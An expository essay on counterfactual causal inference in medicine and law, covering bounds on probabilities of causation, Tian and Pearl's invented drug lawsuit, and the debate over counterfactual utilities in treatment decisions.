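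In Laudy's framework, the twin simulates each person with and without the treatment, using the same noise for both. We then check whether its outcomes match real ones in each arm, first overall and then within subgroups. We also check its prediction for each person under the treatment they received, and compare the average effect it predicts with a trial's result.

Even a twin that predicts everyone's actual outcome perfectly could be wrong about the outcomes that didn't happen. Laudy says we must also assume that the twin is about as accurate for the treatment a person didn't receive as for the one they did. This is easier to believe for two doses of the same drug than for a drug and an operation. Comparing the twin with a trial can reveal some failures of this assumption, but it can't test the coupling.

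Laudy shows this with two simulators of the same treatment. In each, outcomes average 6 with the treatment and 5 without it, both with a standard deviation of 2. Both simulators would pass all the checks. In the first, people who do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it, with a correlation of 0.9, and 87 per cent of people benefit. In the second, the correlation is −0.5, and the treatment benefits only 61 per cent of people and harms the other 39 per cent.

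The last stage of the framework tests how much the coupling matters. One of Laudy's tests reruns the twin with independent noise to see how much the individual effects change. In the vaccine example, this would change the answer from 2/3 to 0.9. The test measures how sensitive the answer is to the coupling, but it can't determine which answer is right.

Laudy also suggests comparing the twin's correlation with data from crossover trials, in which patients receive both treatments one after the other. Like Pearl's proposed follow-up to Joe's trial, this works only if patients respond the same way on both occasions.

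Some researchers use language models as digital twins, for example by describing a person in a prompt and asking how that person would respond to a policy. If we ask about two policies in separate requests, the answers have independent noise. We could ask for both answers at once or fix the seed, but Laudy points out that this only imposes a coupling and doesn't show that the coupling matches real people. Laudy adds that no twin based on a language model has yet passed the full set of checks for a specific causal question.

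The coupling matters less when a twin has little noise left. Suppose the twin in Laudy's example used better measurements, so that outcomes among people with the same measurements had a standard deviation of only 0.2 under each option, and the average benefit in each such group was still 1. If the twin was right about those distributions, at least 98 per cent of people would benefit under *any* coupling.

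## How far can data narrow the answer when the mechanism is unknown?

The claim that at least 98 per cent of people would benefit is a lower bound that holds however each person's two outcomes are paired. Researchers can calculate bounds like this from trials and patient records without knowing the equations. The resulting range can be too wide to be useful, or it can narrow to a single value.

### Three probabilities of causation

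Tian and Pearl (2013) calculated bounds for three quantities in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000. As before, X is 1 for people who receive the treatment, and Y_1 and Y_0 are a person's outcomes with and without it. Y is 1 if the outcome in question occurs.

- The probability of necessity (PN), which we called Q in Joe's case, is P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among people who had neither the treatment nor the outcome, it is the probability that the treatment would have produced the outcome.
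- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0). It is the share of all people who would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it.

If the outcome is death, as in Joe's trial, PNS is the share of patients the treatment would kill. If the outcome is recovery, PNS is the share who would benefit.

The people counted in PNS either receive the treatment and have the outcome, or go without both. This gives an equation that links the three:

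PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

### What a trial alone can show

Suppose a large randomised trial gives us the survival rates with and without a treatment, p1 and p0. Let b be the share of patients who benefit, meaning that they live only if treated, and h the share who live only if untreated. As in Joe's trial, the results fix only the difference between the two, so b = p1 − p0 + h. Since h can't be negative, b is at least p1 − p0. Everyone who benefits survives with the treatment, so b is at most p1. They also all die without it, so b is at most 1 − p0. Together:

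max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ b ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

In the first hospital, 80 per cent would survive with the treatment and 70 per cent without it, so between 10 and 30 per cent benefit. The trial can't narrow this range further, because every value in it fits some mix of response types.

The width of the range equals the smallest of four rates, namely the survival and death rates in each arm. In Joe's trial all four are 1/2, so the range is as wide as it can be. If deaths are rare in either arm, the range is narrow.

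A narrow range for the population can still leave a wide range for someone who died. Suppose 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. By the same reasoning, the drug kills between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent of patients. To get PN for a participant who took the drug and died, we divide both figures by the 1.6 per cent who die with it, which gives a range of 12.5 to 100 per cent.

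The lower limit on PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if RR is above 2, which guarantees that PN is above one half, and they call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". An RR below 2 doesn't show that the drug probably wasn't the cause, because PN may be well above its lower limit.

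### A drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl use these trial figures in an invented lawsuit. Mr. A took the drug to relieve a symptom and died. The manufacturer points to the trial, in which the drug raised the death rate only slightly. Mr. A's side replies that the trial describes patients in general, but he chose the drug himself and died while using it. His side produces records of patients who made their own choice, half of whom took the drug.

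| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 of 1,000 | 14 of 1,000 |
| Patients choosing for themselves | 2 of 1,000 | 28 of 1,000 |

Together, the trial and the records imply that the two users who died would have survived without the drug, even though the records alone seem to help the manufacturer because users died far less often than non-users. The trial implies that if nobody had taken the drug, 1.4 per cent of these 2,000 patients, or 28, would have died. The records already show 28 deaths among the non-users, so every user would have survived without the drug.

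The general formula for PN follows from the same kind of counting. If nobody took the drug, the deaths would come from three groups: non-users who died, users who died and would have died anyway, and users whom the drug saved. The trial gives the total and the records give the number of non-users, so the two groups of users share the remainder. PN is lowest if the drug saved no users, and highest if it saved as many as the figures allow. The bounds are:

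max(0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)) ≤ PN

PN ≤ min(1, [P(Y_0 = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1))

Here P(Y_0 = 1) and P(Y_0 = 0) come from the trial, and the other probabilities come from the records. Of the 2,000 patients in the records, 30 died, so P(Y = 1) is 0.015. Two of those 30 were users, so P(X = 1, Y = 1) is 0.001. The lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. PN can't exceed 1, so it is exactly 1. The calculation doesn't use the 16 deaths among trial participants who took the drug.

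Because PN is 100 per cent, every user who died, including Mr. A, would otherwise have lived, provided the figures are right and he belonged to the population they describe. If PN had been 60 per cent, we couldn't have told whether he was one of the users who would have died anyway.

### What the lawsuit takes for granted

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and they ignore sampling error. In real studies of this size, the answer would depend on it. If 15 of the 1,000 untreated trial participants had died instead of 14, we would expect 30 deaths among the 2,000 patients if nobody took the drug. Two of those 30 would be users. They could be the two users who actually died or two others whom the drug saved, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

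If the trial had recorded 13 deaths, we would expect only 26 deaths without the drug, but 28 non-users died, so the trial and the records would contradict each other. Chance alone typically changes a count of this size by about four deaths, so the court would need much larger studies. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) develops a method for calculating how large studies must be to estimate such bounds.

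The calculation also assumes that the trial and the records cover the same population. Trials often exclude the sickest patients. If this one did, more than 1.4 per cent of the patients in the records would have died without the drug, and we could no longer conclude that all the users would have survived.

A further assumption is that a person who chooses the drug would have the same outcome if a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl say this requires the response to be purely biological and unaffected by the setting. A placebo effect that is stronger among people who choose their own treatment would violate the assumption.

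The calculation doesn't assume that users and non-users are alike. The manufacturer asks the court to ignore the records because they are biased. For example, very ill patients may be more inclined to take the drug. That would be a good reason not to estimate the drug's average effect from the records, but the court already has a trial for that, and it can use the bias to learn who chose the drug.

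### Why people's choices carry information

Randomisation lets a trial measure an average effect, but it also removes any evidence contained in the patient's choice. Tian and Pearl explain that, in the lawsuit, terminally ill patients avoid the drug when they can choose. Nobody needs to know why they avoid it. The trial couldn't reveal this avoidance because it assigned treatment by chance.

The same evidence can show what the drug did in the trial where 10 per cent of patients die with it and 10 per cent die without it. Mueller and Pearl suppose that a survey finds that everyone who chooses for themselves whether to take the drug survives. Those who would die with the drug must be among the people who avoid it, and those who would die without it must be among the people who take it. The drug therefore kills a tenth of patients and saves another tenth.

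Suppose instead that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it lived. Anyone who would die without the drug must then be among those who chose it, and they all died with it, so the drug saves nobody. Since the two death rates in the trial are equal, it also kills nobody.

If people's choices had nothing to do with how they would fare, the death rates in the records would match those in the trial and wouldn't narrow the bounds. The records help because of confounding, which researchers usually try to remove. Mueller and Pearl also give an example in which a drug has the same average effect on men and women in the trial, but adding the records shows that it harms only men.

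Measured features, such as those recorded in medical studies, can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. For example, suppose a blood test divides Joe's trial into two equal groups. In one group 90 per cent die in each arm, and in the other 10 per cent do. The treatment would kill at most a tenth of each group. If Joe belonged to the high-risk group, the probability that he would have lived without the treatment is at most 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. If he belonged to the low-risk group, that probability could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

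### Mr. B considers taking the drug

Another patient in Tian and Pearl, Mr. B, is thinking of starting the drug. The records suggest a risk of death of 0.2 per cent and the trial 1.6 per cent, but neither figure is specific to people who, like him, chose not to take the drug and survived. The relevant quantity for them is PS.

The trial implies that 32 of the 2,000 patients in the records would have died if all of them had taken the drug. Two users did die, so the other 30 would have been non-users. If the drug could not have saved any of the 28 non-users who died, they would be among those 30, and the remaining two would come from the 972 non-users who survived. A surviving non-user's risk of dying if they had taken the drug would then be 0.2 per cent. If the drug would have saved all 28, all 30 deaths would come from the survivors, and that risk would be 3.1 per cent.

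Mr. B's risk is therefore between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, and the upper end is almost twice the trial's figure. This range also assumes that his sensitivity to the drug hasn't changed since the records were made. Researchers could measure the risk directly by giving the drug to a random sample of people who have so far gone without it.

### Assuming that the treatment works in one direction

We could give Mr. B a single figure if we knew that the drug never saves anyone. This assumption is monotonicity in the opposite direction to "no harm". For a harmful exposure such as smoking, epidemiologists often call it "no prevention".

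Either version turns a range into a single value. If a treatment harms nobody, h is 0 and the share who benefit is exactly p1 − p0, which is 10 per cent in the first hospital. In the lawsuit, if the drug never prevents death, PN and PS equal their lower bounds. Mr. B's risk is then 0.2 per cent. The answer about Mr. A doesn't change, because the data had already determined it.

Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR as the "attributable fraction", the share of cases due to an exposure. Tian and Pearl show that it equals PN if the exposure never protects anyone and there is no confounding. If there is no confounding but the exposure protects some people, it is only a lower limit on PN. With confounding, it can be far off, as in the lawsuit, where the trial's relative risk gives 12.5 per cent and the correct value is 100 per cent.

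Data can refute monotonicity. If a drug never prevents death, a trial can't find fewer deaths with it than without it, apart from sampling error. Records add a stricter test. The death rate among people choosing for themselves must lie between the rates if nobody took the drug and if everybody did:

P(Y_0 = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1)

The survey in which everyone survived fails this test, because its death rate of zero is below the trial's 10 per cent. The lawsuit data pass, since 0.014, 0.015 and 0.016 are in the right order. But passing doesn't prove that the drug never saves anyone. As we saw with Mr. B, the figures could be the same even if the drug would have saved all 28 non-users who died. Tian and Pearl prove that whenever data satisfy these inequalities and the limits that hold for any drug, the data fit some model in which the drug never prevents death.

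A trial alone helps even less if we only want to know whether a treatment affects everyone in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) studies this question. If the participants are a sample from a large population, the trial can't refute the assumption that everyone is affected in the same direction, just as Joe's trial couldn't rule out that the treatment affected nobody.

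If we care only about the participants, the trial contains a little information. Suppose there are two patients and one receives the treatment. If one would live either way and the other would die either way, exactly one survives. If the treatment would help one and harm the other, either both survive or both die. Repeating the assignment many times on the same two people would distinguish these cases, but we can run it only once. If both survive, they may be two people who would have lived either way.

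Chen and colleagues found that larger trials have the same weakness. With 30 participants, half of them treated, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent can detect any given violation at most 31 per cent of the time. The test that reaches 31 per cent does so when the treatment would help 12 people and harm 18, but it never detects a violation when the numbers are 13 and 17. Averaged over similar mixes of response types, such tests detect violations at most 12.6 per cent of the time, however large the trial.

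Seeing the results would change some people's beliefs about monotonicity, but Chen and colleagues prove that, for any even number of participants, a person could start with beliefs about it that no result would change.

### When there are records but no trial

Without a trial, the records put no limits on PN, even if we assume monotonicity. They do limit PNS, which can't exceed the share of people who either had both the treatment and the outcome or had neither. Its lower limit is always zero.

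*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) tested such limits on 2,000 simulated causal models with 500 people each, in which an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. Three methods that calculate the narrowest range the data allow, including Tian and Pearl's formula, agreed with one another, and their ranges always included the true PNS. But the ranges were 52 percentage points wide on average.

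A method that fits many models to the data and takes the range of their answers did slightly better. The range was 48 points wide on average and missed the true value in 0.8 per cent of cases. The method took about 75 minutes on average, compared with a second for the formula.

Maringgele then added an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. This reduced the average width to between 42 and 44 points for the methods that used it, but one of them gave bounds that excluded the true value in 17 per cent of the cases where it gave an answer. Tian and Pearl's formula, which does not use the instrument, gave a width of about 50 points, and its bounds always contained the true value. In theory, exact bounds should always do so, and Maringgele suggests that random noise in the simulated data may have violated the methods' assumptions.

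Another method assumes that the unrecorded factor varies little from person to person. When the variation was very small and Maringgele gave the method the correct amount, its average range was 36 points wide, compared with 48 for the formula. At every higher level of variation he tested, the formula gave the narrower range. Across the whole study, which also covered average effects, narrower ranges tended to miss the true value more often.

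None of these simulations included a trial, so we can't tell from them how narrow the combined bounds would be in practice. But they suggest that someone with only records should expect a wide range and be suspicious of a narrow one until they know which assumption produced it.

### Recording a choice before overriding it

In the lawsuit, we used subtraction, the algebraic trick that Shpitser and Pearl mention, to work out how users would have fared without the drug. Subtraction is not enough when there are more than two options. Suppose patients choose between drug A, drug B and no treatment, and we want to know how those who chose B would have fared on A. A trial gives the death rate if everyone took A, and the records give the death rate among those who chose A. Subtracting leaves the death rate on A for everyone else, a group that mixes those who chose B with those who chose no treatment.

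Shpitser and Pearl show that experiments can separate these groups only if the causal diagram has a suitable structure. For PNS, the diagram doesn't help whenever the treatment directly affects the outcome. Further assumptions still can, and in linear models, for example, experiments determine every counterfactual. Shpitser and Pearl therefore reject Dawid's view that such questions are metaphysical, and ask instead whether we know enough to answer them.

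Researchers can also change the experiment so that it records what each person would naturally choose and then randomises what they receive. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies such designs. If patients say they would take drug B and a coin toss assigns them A, we can observe how people who prefer B do on A. This works with any number of options and doesn't need subtraction.

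For the lawsuit, such a study would follow people who would have chosen the drug but were assigned to go without it. With only two options, its bounds on PN would be no narrower than those from combining the trial with the records, but it would remove the worry that the two sources cover different populations. The study requires people to report their choice accurately, and patients who know their treatment will be assigned at random regardless may not give that choice much thought.

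This design can't show directly what would have happened without the drug to a patient who took it and died. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Even if doctors could reverse a drug's effects and start again, the patient might have developed a tolerance and would in effect be a new unit. We can observe a patient's choice together with his outcome under an assigned treatment, but not his outcomes under two treatments. Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference follows from this as a special case.

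*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* makes the same distinction between defining a counterfactual and being able to sample it. PN can be defined but not sampled, although the lawsuit shows that data can sometimes determine it anyway.

The limit is less severe when the two outcomes come from different mechanisms. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college where one computer program decides on admission and another on scholarships, both using the same CV. The college wants to know how often an applicant would be admitted as a member of one race but refused a scholarship as a member of another. It can find out by giving the two programs copies of the CV with names that suggest different races, because each program has to evaluate the applicant only once.

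In the simulations, nearly half of the college's 1,000 attempts to train fair programs exceeded the 5 per cent limit on unfairness when it used only standard experimental measures, but almost all met the limit when it used the counterfactual measure. The method works only if the name is the programs' only information about an applicant's race. If the CV also lists a school or a club that suggests race, changing the name would change only part of that information.

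## Which decisions about a person need a counterfactual?

To work out what would have happened to one person, we need assumptions about how the outcome comes about, or an unusually informative combination of data. Many decisions about people can be made without working this out. Whether a counterfactual is needed depends on whether the outcome is already known, and sometimes on what the decision-maker cares about.

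### Before and after the outcome

Suppose a manager at the invented hospital in the first section wants to forecast how many of next month's treated patients will die. This forecast needs only the association between treatment and death, so the 40 per cent death rate in the records is the right figure to use. The doctors treat the sickest patients, but that doesn't bias the forecast as long as they keep doing so.

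A doctor choosing a treatment for a new patient needs to know how similar patients would fare under each option, which is a question about interventions. *The difference between intervention and counterfactuals* points out that we can't calculate a counterfactual at this stage, because there is no outcome yet to reason back from. Van Amsterdam adds that a real patient would need to know how much outcomes vary as well as their average. A trial can show this variation too, since it records the spread of outcomes in each arm.

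If the patient receives the treatment and dies, his family may ask whether it killed him. To answer, we need a counterfactual, the probability of necessity. They may also ask whether the doctor was wrong to give it, which is a different question because we usually judge a decision by what the doctor could have known at the time.

If the figures in the drug lawsuit were right, for example, the drug certainly caused Mr. A's death. But only 2 in 1,000 users died, so a doctor who recommended it to him would have had little reason to expect his death.

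Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, discuss one interpretation of American malpractice law that combines the two questions. Under this interpretation, a doctor is liable only if someone could have determined beforehand that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. Trial results are enough to apply this test, because it is met only if everyone like the patient dies in the treatment arm and lives in the other. They aren't enough for a court that asks whether the treatment *probably* caused the death. In Joe's trial, half of each arm died, so the probability that the treatment caused the death could be anything from 0 to 1.

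Mr. B, who survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it, is a less obvious case. He is asking about a dose he hasn't taken yet, although Tian and Pearl write his risk as a counterfactual. He needs the counterfactual formula only because nobody has run a trial among people with his history.

| Decision | What we need to know | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting deaths under current practice | Death rates in the records | Association |
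| Choosing a treatment, if only the outcome matters | Outcomes under each option for people with the same known features | Intervention |
| Choosing a treatment, if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one | How the outcomes under each option pair up within the same person | Counterfactual |
| Judging whether a doctor chose reasonably | What she could have known about the outcomes under each option | Intervention |
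| Judging whether a treatment caused a death | Whether the person would have lived without it, given that he died with it | Counterfactual |

Most of the disagreement is about choosing a treatment, where the level we need depends on our values.

### If only the outcome matters

To find the expected utility of an option, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and nothing else matters. The expected utility of treating a patient is then p1, the survival rate with treatment among people with his known features. The expected utility of not treating him is p0, their survival rate without it. We should treat him if p1 is higher than p0.

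The pairing of outcomes makes no difference here. As before, let b be the share of these people who live only if treated and h the share who live only if untreated. The difference p1 − p0 equals b − h, and it stays the same under a different pairing because b and h rise or fall by the same amount. In Joe's trial, a patient who knows nothing else about himself has a 1/2 chance of survival whether or not he takes the treatment, however many people it kills. The same reasoning works if we value years of life instead of survival, or if the treatment has a cost.

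Mueller and Pearl see such cases differently. They consider a pain-relieving drug that could either have no effect on anyone's survival or save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. In the second case, they expect the drug to scare away people who don't urgently need pain relief.

But a patient who doesn't know how he would respond has a 10 per cent chance of dying with or without the drug. If he cares only about surviving and avoiding pain, he should take it. Refusing would make sense only if he suspected that he was one of the people it would kill, or if he minded dying from the drug more than dying from his illness.

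### If causing a death is worse

Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. Let w be the number of lives a treatment must save to make up for each death it causes. We should then treat if b is greater than w × h. Since b = p1 − p0 + h, this is the same as:

p1 − p0 > (w − 1)h

If w is 1, the share of patients the treatment harms, h, drops out and we only need to compare survival rates. If w is higher, we also need to know something about h, which a trial doesn't determine.

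Sarvet and Stensrud call a utility "interventionist" if it depends only on the treatment a patient receives and the outcome that follows, and "counterfactual" if it also depends on the outcome the patient would have had under the other treatment. A utility with w above 1 is counterfactual, because the loss from a treated patient's death depends on whether he would otherwise have lived.

### A drug with the same average effect on men and women

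Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49 per cent of men and 48.9 per cent of women survive with the drug, and 21 per cent of both sexes survive without it. Once the drug is on sale, a survey finds that 70 per cent of each sex choose to take it. Among those who take it, 70 per cent of the men survive but only 27 per cent of the women. Among those who avoid it, 70 per cent of both sexes survive.

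We can work out how the drug affects men by counting, as in the lawsuit. Out of 1,000 men, 700 take the drug, and 490 of them live and 210 die. The other 300 avoid it, and 210 of them live and 90 die.

1. If nobody took the drug, the trial implies that 210 of the 1,000 men would live. The men who avoid it already account for all 210, so none of the men who take it would live without it. The drug therefore saves the 490 who live, and the 210 who die would have died anyway.
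2. If everybody took the drug, the trial implies that 490 men would live. The men who take it already account for all 490, so none of the men who avoid it would live with it. It would therefore kill the 210 who live without it, and the other 90 would die either way.

Out of 1,000 women, 700 take the drug, of whom 189 live and 511 die. Of the 300 who avoid it, 210 live, as with the men. If nobody took it, 210 women would live, and again these are all women who avoid it, so the drug saves the 189 who take it and live. If everybody took it, 489 would live. Since 189 of these already take it, the other 300 must be all the women who avoid it, including the 90 who die without it.

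| Response to the drug | Men who take it | Men who avoid it | Women who take it | Women who avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live only with it | 490 | 0 | 189 | 90 |
| Live only without it | 0 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Live either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| Die either way | 210 | 90 | 511 | 0 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

The drug benefits 28 per cent of women and harms none, while it benefits 49 per cent of men and harms 21 per cent. The average effect is a gain of 28 percentage points in both groups, so the trial could not reveal this difference.

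Giving the drug to all 1,000 men would save 490 and kill 210. This is worthwhile if w is below 490/210, or about 2.3. A doctor who thinks two lives saved make up for one death caused would treat all the men. One who requires three would treat none if she could not tell which men the drug would kill. Both doctors would treat all the women.

These figures could also matter to someone who cares only about survival. Mueller and Pearl imagine a genetic or other marker that identifies the 210 men the drug would kill. If doctors gave the drug only to the other 790, 490 of them would live, or 62 per cent. The 210 would live without it, so survival among men would rise from 49 to 70 per cent. No marker could raise survival among women above 49 per cent, because the drug already saves every woman who can be saved. A health service could use these figures to decide where to look for a marker, although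 it would still need a trial to test a particular marker.

Mueller and Pearl also criticise a common summary of trial results, the number needed to treat. This is the number of people who must receive a treatment to prevent one more death, and researchers usually calculate it as 1/(p1 − p0). For this drug it is about 3.6 for both sexes. Mueller and Pearl argue that "prevent" is a counterfactual word and that the right formula is 1/b, which gives about 2 for men. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Treating 100 men prevents 49 deaths and causes 21, so the usual formula is based on the net reduction of 28 deaths, while 1/b is based on all 49 prevented.

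### Does a separate weight on harm cost lives?

Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn wrote *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* in response to this approach, which they call "dangerously misguided". Their main argument is that it can reduce the number of survivors. A doctor with a weight of 3 would leave all the men untreated, and 21 per cent would survive instead of 49 per cent. (The paper swaps the men's probabilities of benefit and harm, but the conclusion is right for the correct figures.) Treating whenever the average effect is positive saves at least as many people as any other rule that uses the same information, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how saving fewer could be ethical.

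Sarvet and Stensrud draw the same conclusion about public policy, writing that under counterfactual utilities, "in general, more people will die". In this example, withholding the drug from 1,000 men would avoid killing 210 of them, but 490 others whom it could have saved would die.

This argument proves which policy leaves more people alive, but not that only the number of survivors matters. A doctor who uses a weight of 3 denies the second claim. She accepts that more patients will die, but thinks this is less bad than killing 210 who would have lived.

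Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody could check whether such a policy was working. We can count survivors, but if an untreated man dies, we can't observe whether the drug would have saved him. And when the data give only a range for h, analysts have to choose a decision rule. Minimising the largest possible regret can lead to a different treatment than making the worst possible result as good as it can be. Despite these objections, Sarvet and Stensrud say they aren't promoting either approach.

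Dawid and Senn are also sceptical that a trial and a survey would cover similar enough people. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs that consisted of two trials with nearly identical designs. The patients in the two trials differed in important ways before treatment, and even those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes.

Such differences would matter a great deal in Mueller and Pearl's example. In the survey, 210 of every 1,000 men chose not to take the drug and survived. In the trial, 21 per cent of men survived without the drug, which is the lowest rate consistent with the survey. If the rate had been 20 per cent, the two sets of results would contradict each other. With 1,000 patients in an arm, chance alone typically shifts the rate by about 1.3 percentage points.

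### Using the patient's own inclination

Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". In their example of the men, the trial shows a gain of 28 percentage points, so a doctor who looked only at the effects of interventions would treat every man and never discover that the drug kills a fifth of them. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers use to calculate real quantities.

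Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that this comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. The survey recorded what each man chose, and a doctor can ask a new patient what he would choose. His inclination is then a known feature, like his age, and we can compare survival with and without the drug among men with the same inclination.

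We already have the figures. Of the 700 men who take the drug, 490 live, and none would live without it. Of the 300 who avoid it, 210 live, and none would live with it. The same calculation for women gives the last two rows of this table:

| Patient's inclination | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |
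| Women who would take it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 100% | 70% |

Every figure in the table is a survival rate under an intervention. A doctor who cares only about survival would give the drug just to the men who want it. Under this policy, 700 out of 1,000 men would live (490 + 210), or 70 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if she treated them all. The drug would kill none of the men she treated, so a doctor who also gave weight to avoiding harm would do the same.

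This doesn't mean that doctors should always do what patients want. If each woman followed her own inclination, 399 out of 1,000 (189 + 210) would live, or about 40 per cent. If all of them took the drug, 49 per cent would live, because it also helps the women who would avoid it.

The method also requires inclinations to mean the same thing as they did in the survey. Suppose the men who avoided the drug did so because they had noticed symptoms that made it dangerous for them. If an advertising campaign then persuaded them to want it, their stated inclination would no longer indicate the danger.

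Sarvet and Stensrud prove why the two approaches agree. Suppose a trial and a survey cover the same population. If the treatment lowers average survival among those inclined to take it or among those inclined to avoid it, a counterfactual analysis of the data proves that the treatment harms someone. Otherwise, the analysis cannot prove this.

If survival in one of these groups is 70 per cent without the drug and 0 per cent with it, the drug must harm at least 70 per cent of the group. If survival is at least as high with the drug as without it, the data are consistent with no harm in that group. So the lowest possible amount of harm is above zero only if at least one group has lower survival with the drug than without it.

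The example of the men therefore doesn't show that we need counterfactuals to detect harm. But a treatment can harm some people without lowering average survival in either group, and then neither analysis can prove the harm. A doctor who gives harm a high weight would still want to know how many people the treatment might harm, and might choose differently from one who looks only at survival.

We can also rarely calculate the exact amount of harm. Dawid and Senn show that this is possible only if, for each inclination, we can predict the outcome of at least one option with certainty. In the example, all the men would have died if they had gone against their inclination, so they were, as Sarvet and Stensrud remark, exceptionally good at avoiding certain death.

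### Deciding without an exact figure

We don't always need an exact figure for harm. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point out that an upper limit can be enough to justify a treatment. If the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points and w is 3, treating everyone is worthwhile as long as the drug harms less than 28/(3 − 1) = 14 per cent of patients. (Their own measure of harm aversion is w − 1.)

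With the trial alone, the drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 21 per cent of patients. That range is narrow enough to decide whether to treat for any weight below 2.3, but not for a weight of 3. Dawid and Senn use another set of survey figures to show that harm can remain uncertain even with trial and survey data together. In their example, the drug harms between 0 and 12 per cent of patients. Watson and Beckers note that this upper limit is below 14 per cent, the cutoff for a weight of 3, so a doctor with that weight should treat without knowing the exact percentage harmed.

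Watson and Beckers then give an example where the data don't settle the decision. The trial results are the same, but of the 70 per cent of patients who choose the drug, 40 per cent recover, compared with 47 per cent of those who avoid it. The drug could harm up to 16 per cent of patients, which would be too many to justify treatment at a weight of 3.

They also assume that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. Outcomes in their models can depend partly on chance, so a treated patient can still die by bad luck when he would have lived untreated. But the assumption lowers the upper limit on harm to 11.5 per cent, so a doctor with a weight of 3 should treat. The trial and survey figures are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it, so the doctor would need a medical reason to believe it.

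### Is it consistent to care about what didn't happen?

Some critics argue that counterfactual utilities are irrational. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use a Russian roulette example, which Mikhaeil also describes in a blog post, *The Application Matters* (2026). A player has to fire a revolver at himself. It has one bullet in six chambers, but he may switch to a revolver with one bullet in seven chambers, which lowers his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

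Suppose his outcomes with the two guns are independent. The probability that switching saves him is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and the probability that it kills him when he would otherwise have lived is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If causing a death is twice as bad as saving a life is good, he should keep the more dangerous gun.

This result depends on the coupling as well as the weight. If the same draw determined both outcomes, so that anyone who survived with six chambers would also survive with seven, switching would save 1 player in 42 and kill nobody. The player should then switch whatever the weight.

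Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. The axioms require that we can compare any two options, and that if we prefer A to B and B to C, we also prefer A to C. They also require that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse our preference between them, and that small changes in probability don't abruptly change our preferences.

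Koch and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that counterfactual utilities can satisfy all four axioms, depending on how we describe the options. If we describe each gun only by the player's chance of survival, his choice looks irrational. If we also include what would have happened with the other gun, the options differ in more than his chance of survival, and he can consistently prefer the gun that is less likely to kill him when he would have survived with the other.

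To rule out such preferences, we need a further axiom. Koch and colleagues show that a decision-maker who satisfies the other axioms has a standard utility if she also doesn't care what would have happened under the options she rejected. The two sides disagree about this further axiom, so the usual axioms of rationality can't settle their dispute.

A doctor's preferences can still be inconsistent in practice if she compares treatments two at a time and judges each by what would have happened under the other. She may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Koch and colleagues show that she can avoid this by evaluating every treatment against the same full set of alternatives.

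There is also some evidence that people care about the options they gave up. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. But most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, although the second choice just divides both probabilities in the first by four. No utility that depends only on the money received fits both preferences. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret can fit them, because someone who gambles and gets nothing regrets giving up a certain $3,000.

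This helps explain how people choose, but it doesn't show that doctors should choose the same way. A gambler who turns down a certain $3,000 knows what he has lost, but a patient usually never finds out how he would have done with the other treatment.

### Which preferences can a trial serve?

Some counterfactual utilities don't require any information about how a person's outcomes under different options are related. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) analyses losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. It calls a loss additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under only one option, plus a part that is the same whatever we decide. It proves that we can always determine from trial data which of two policies has the lower expected loss if and only if the loss is additive.

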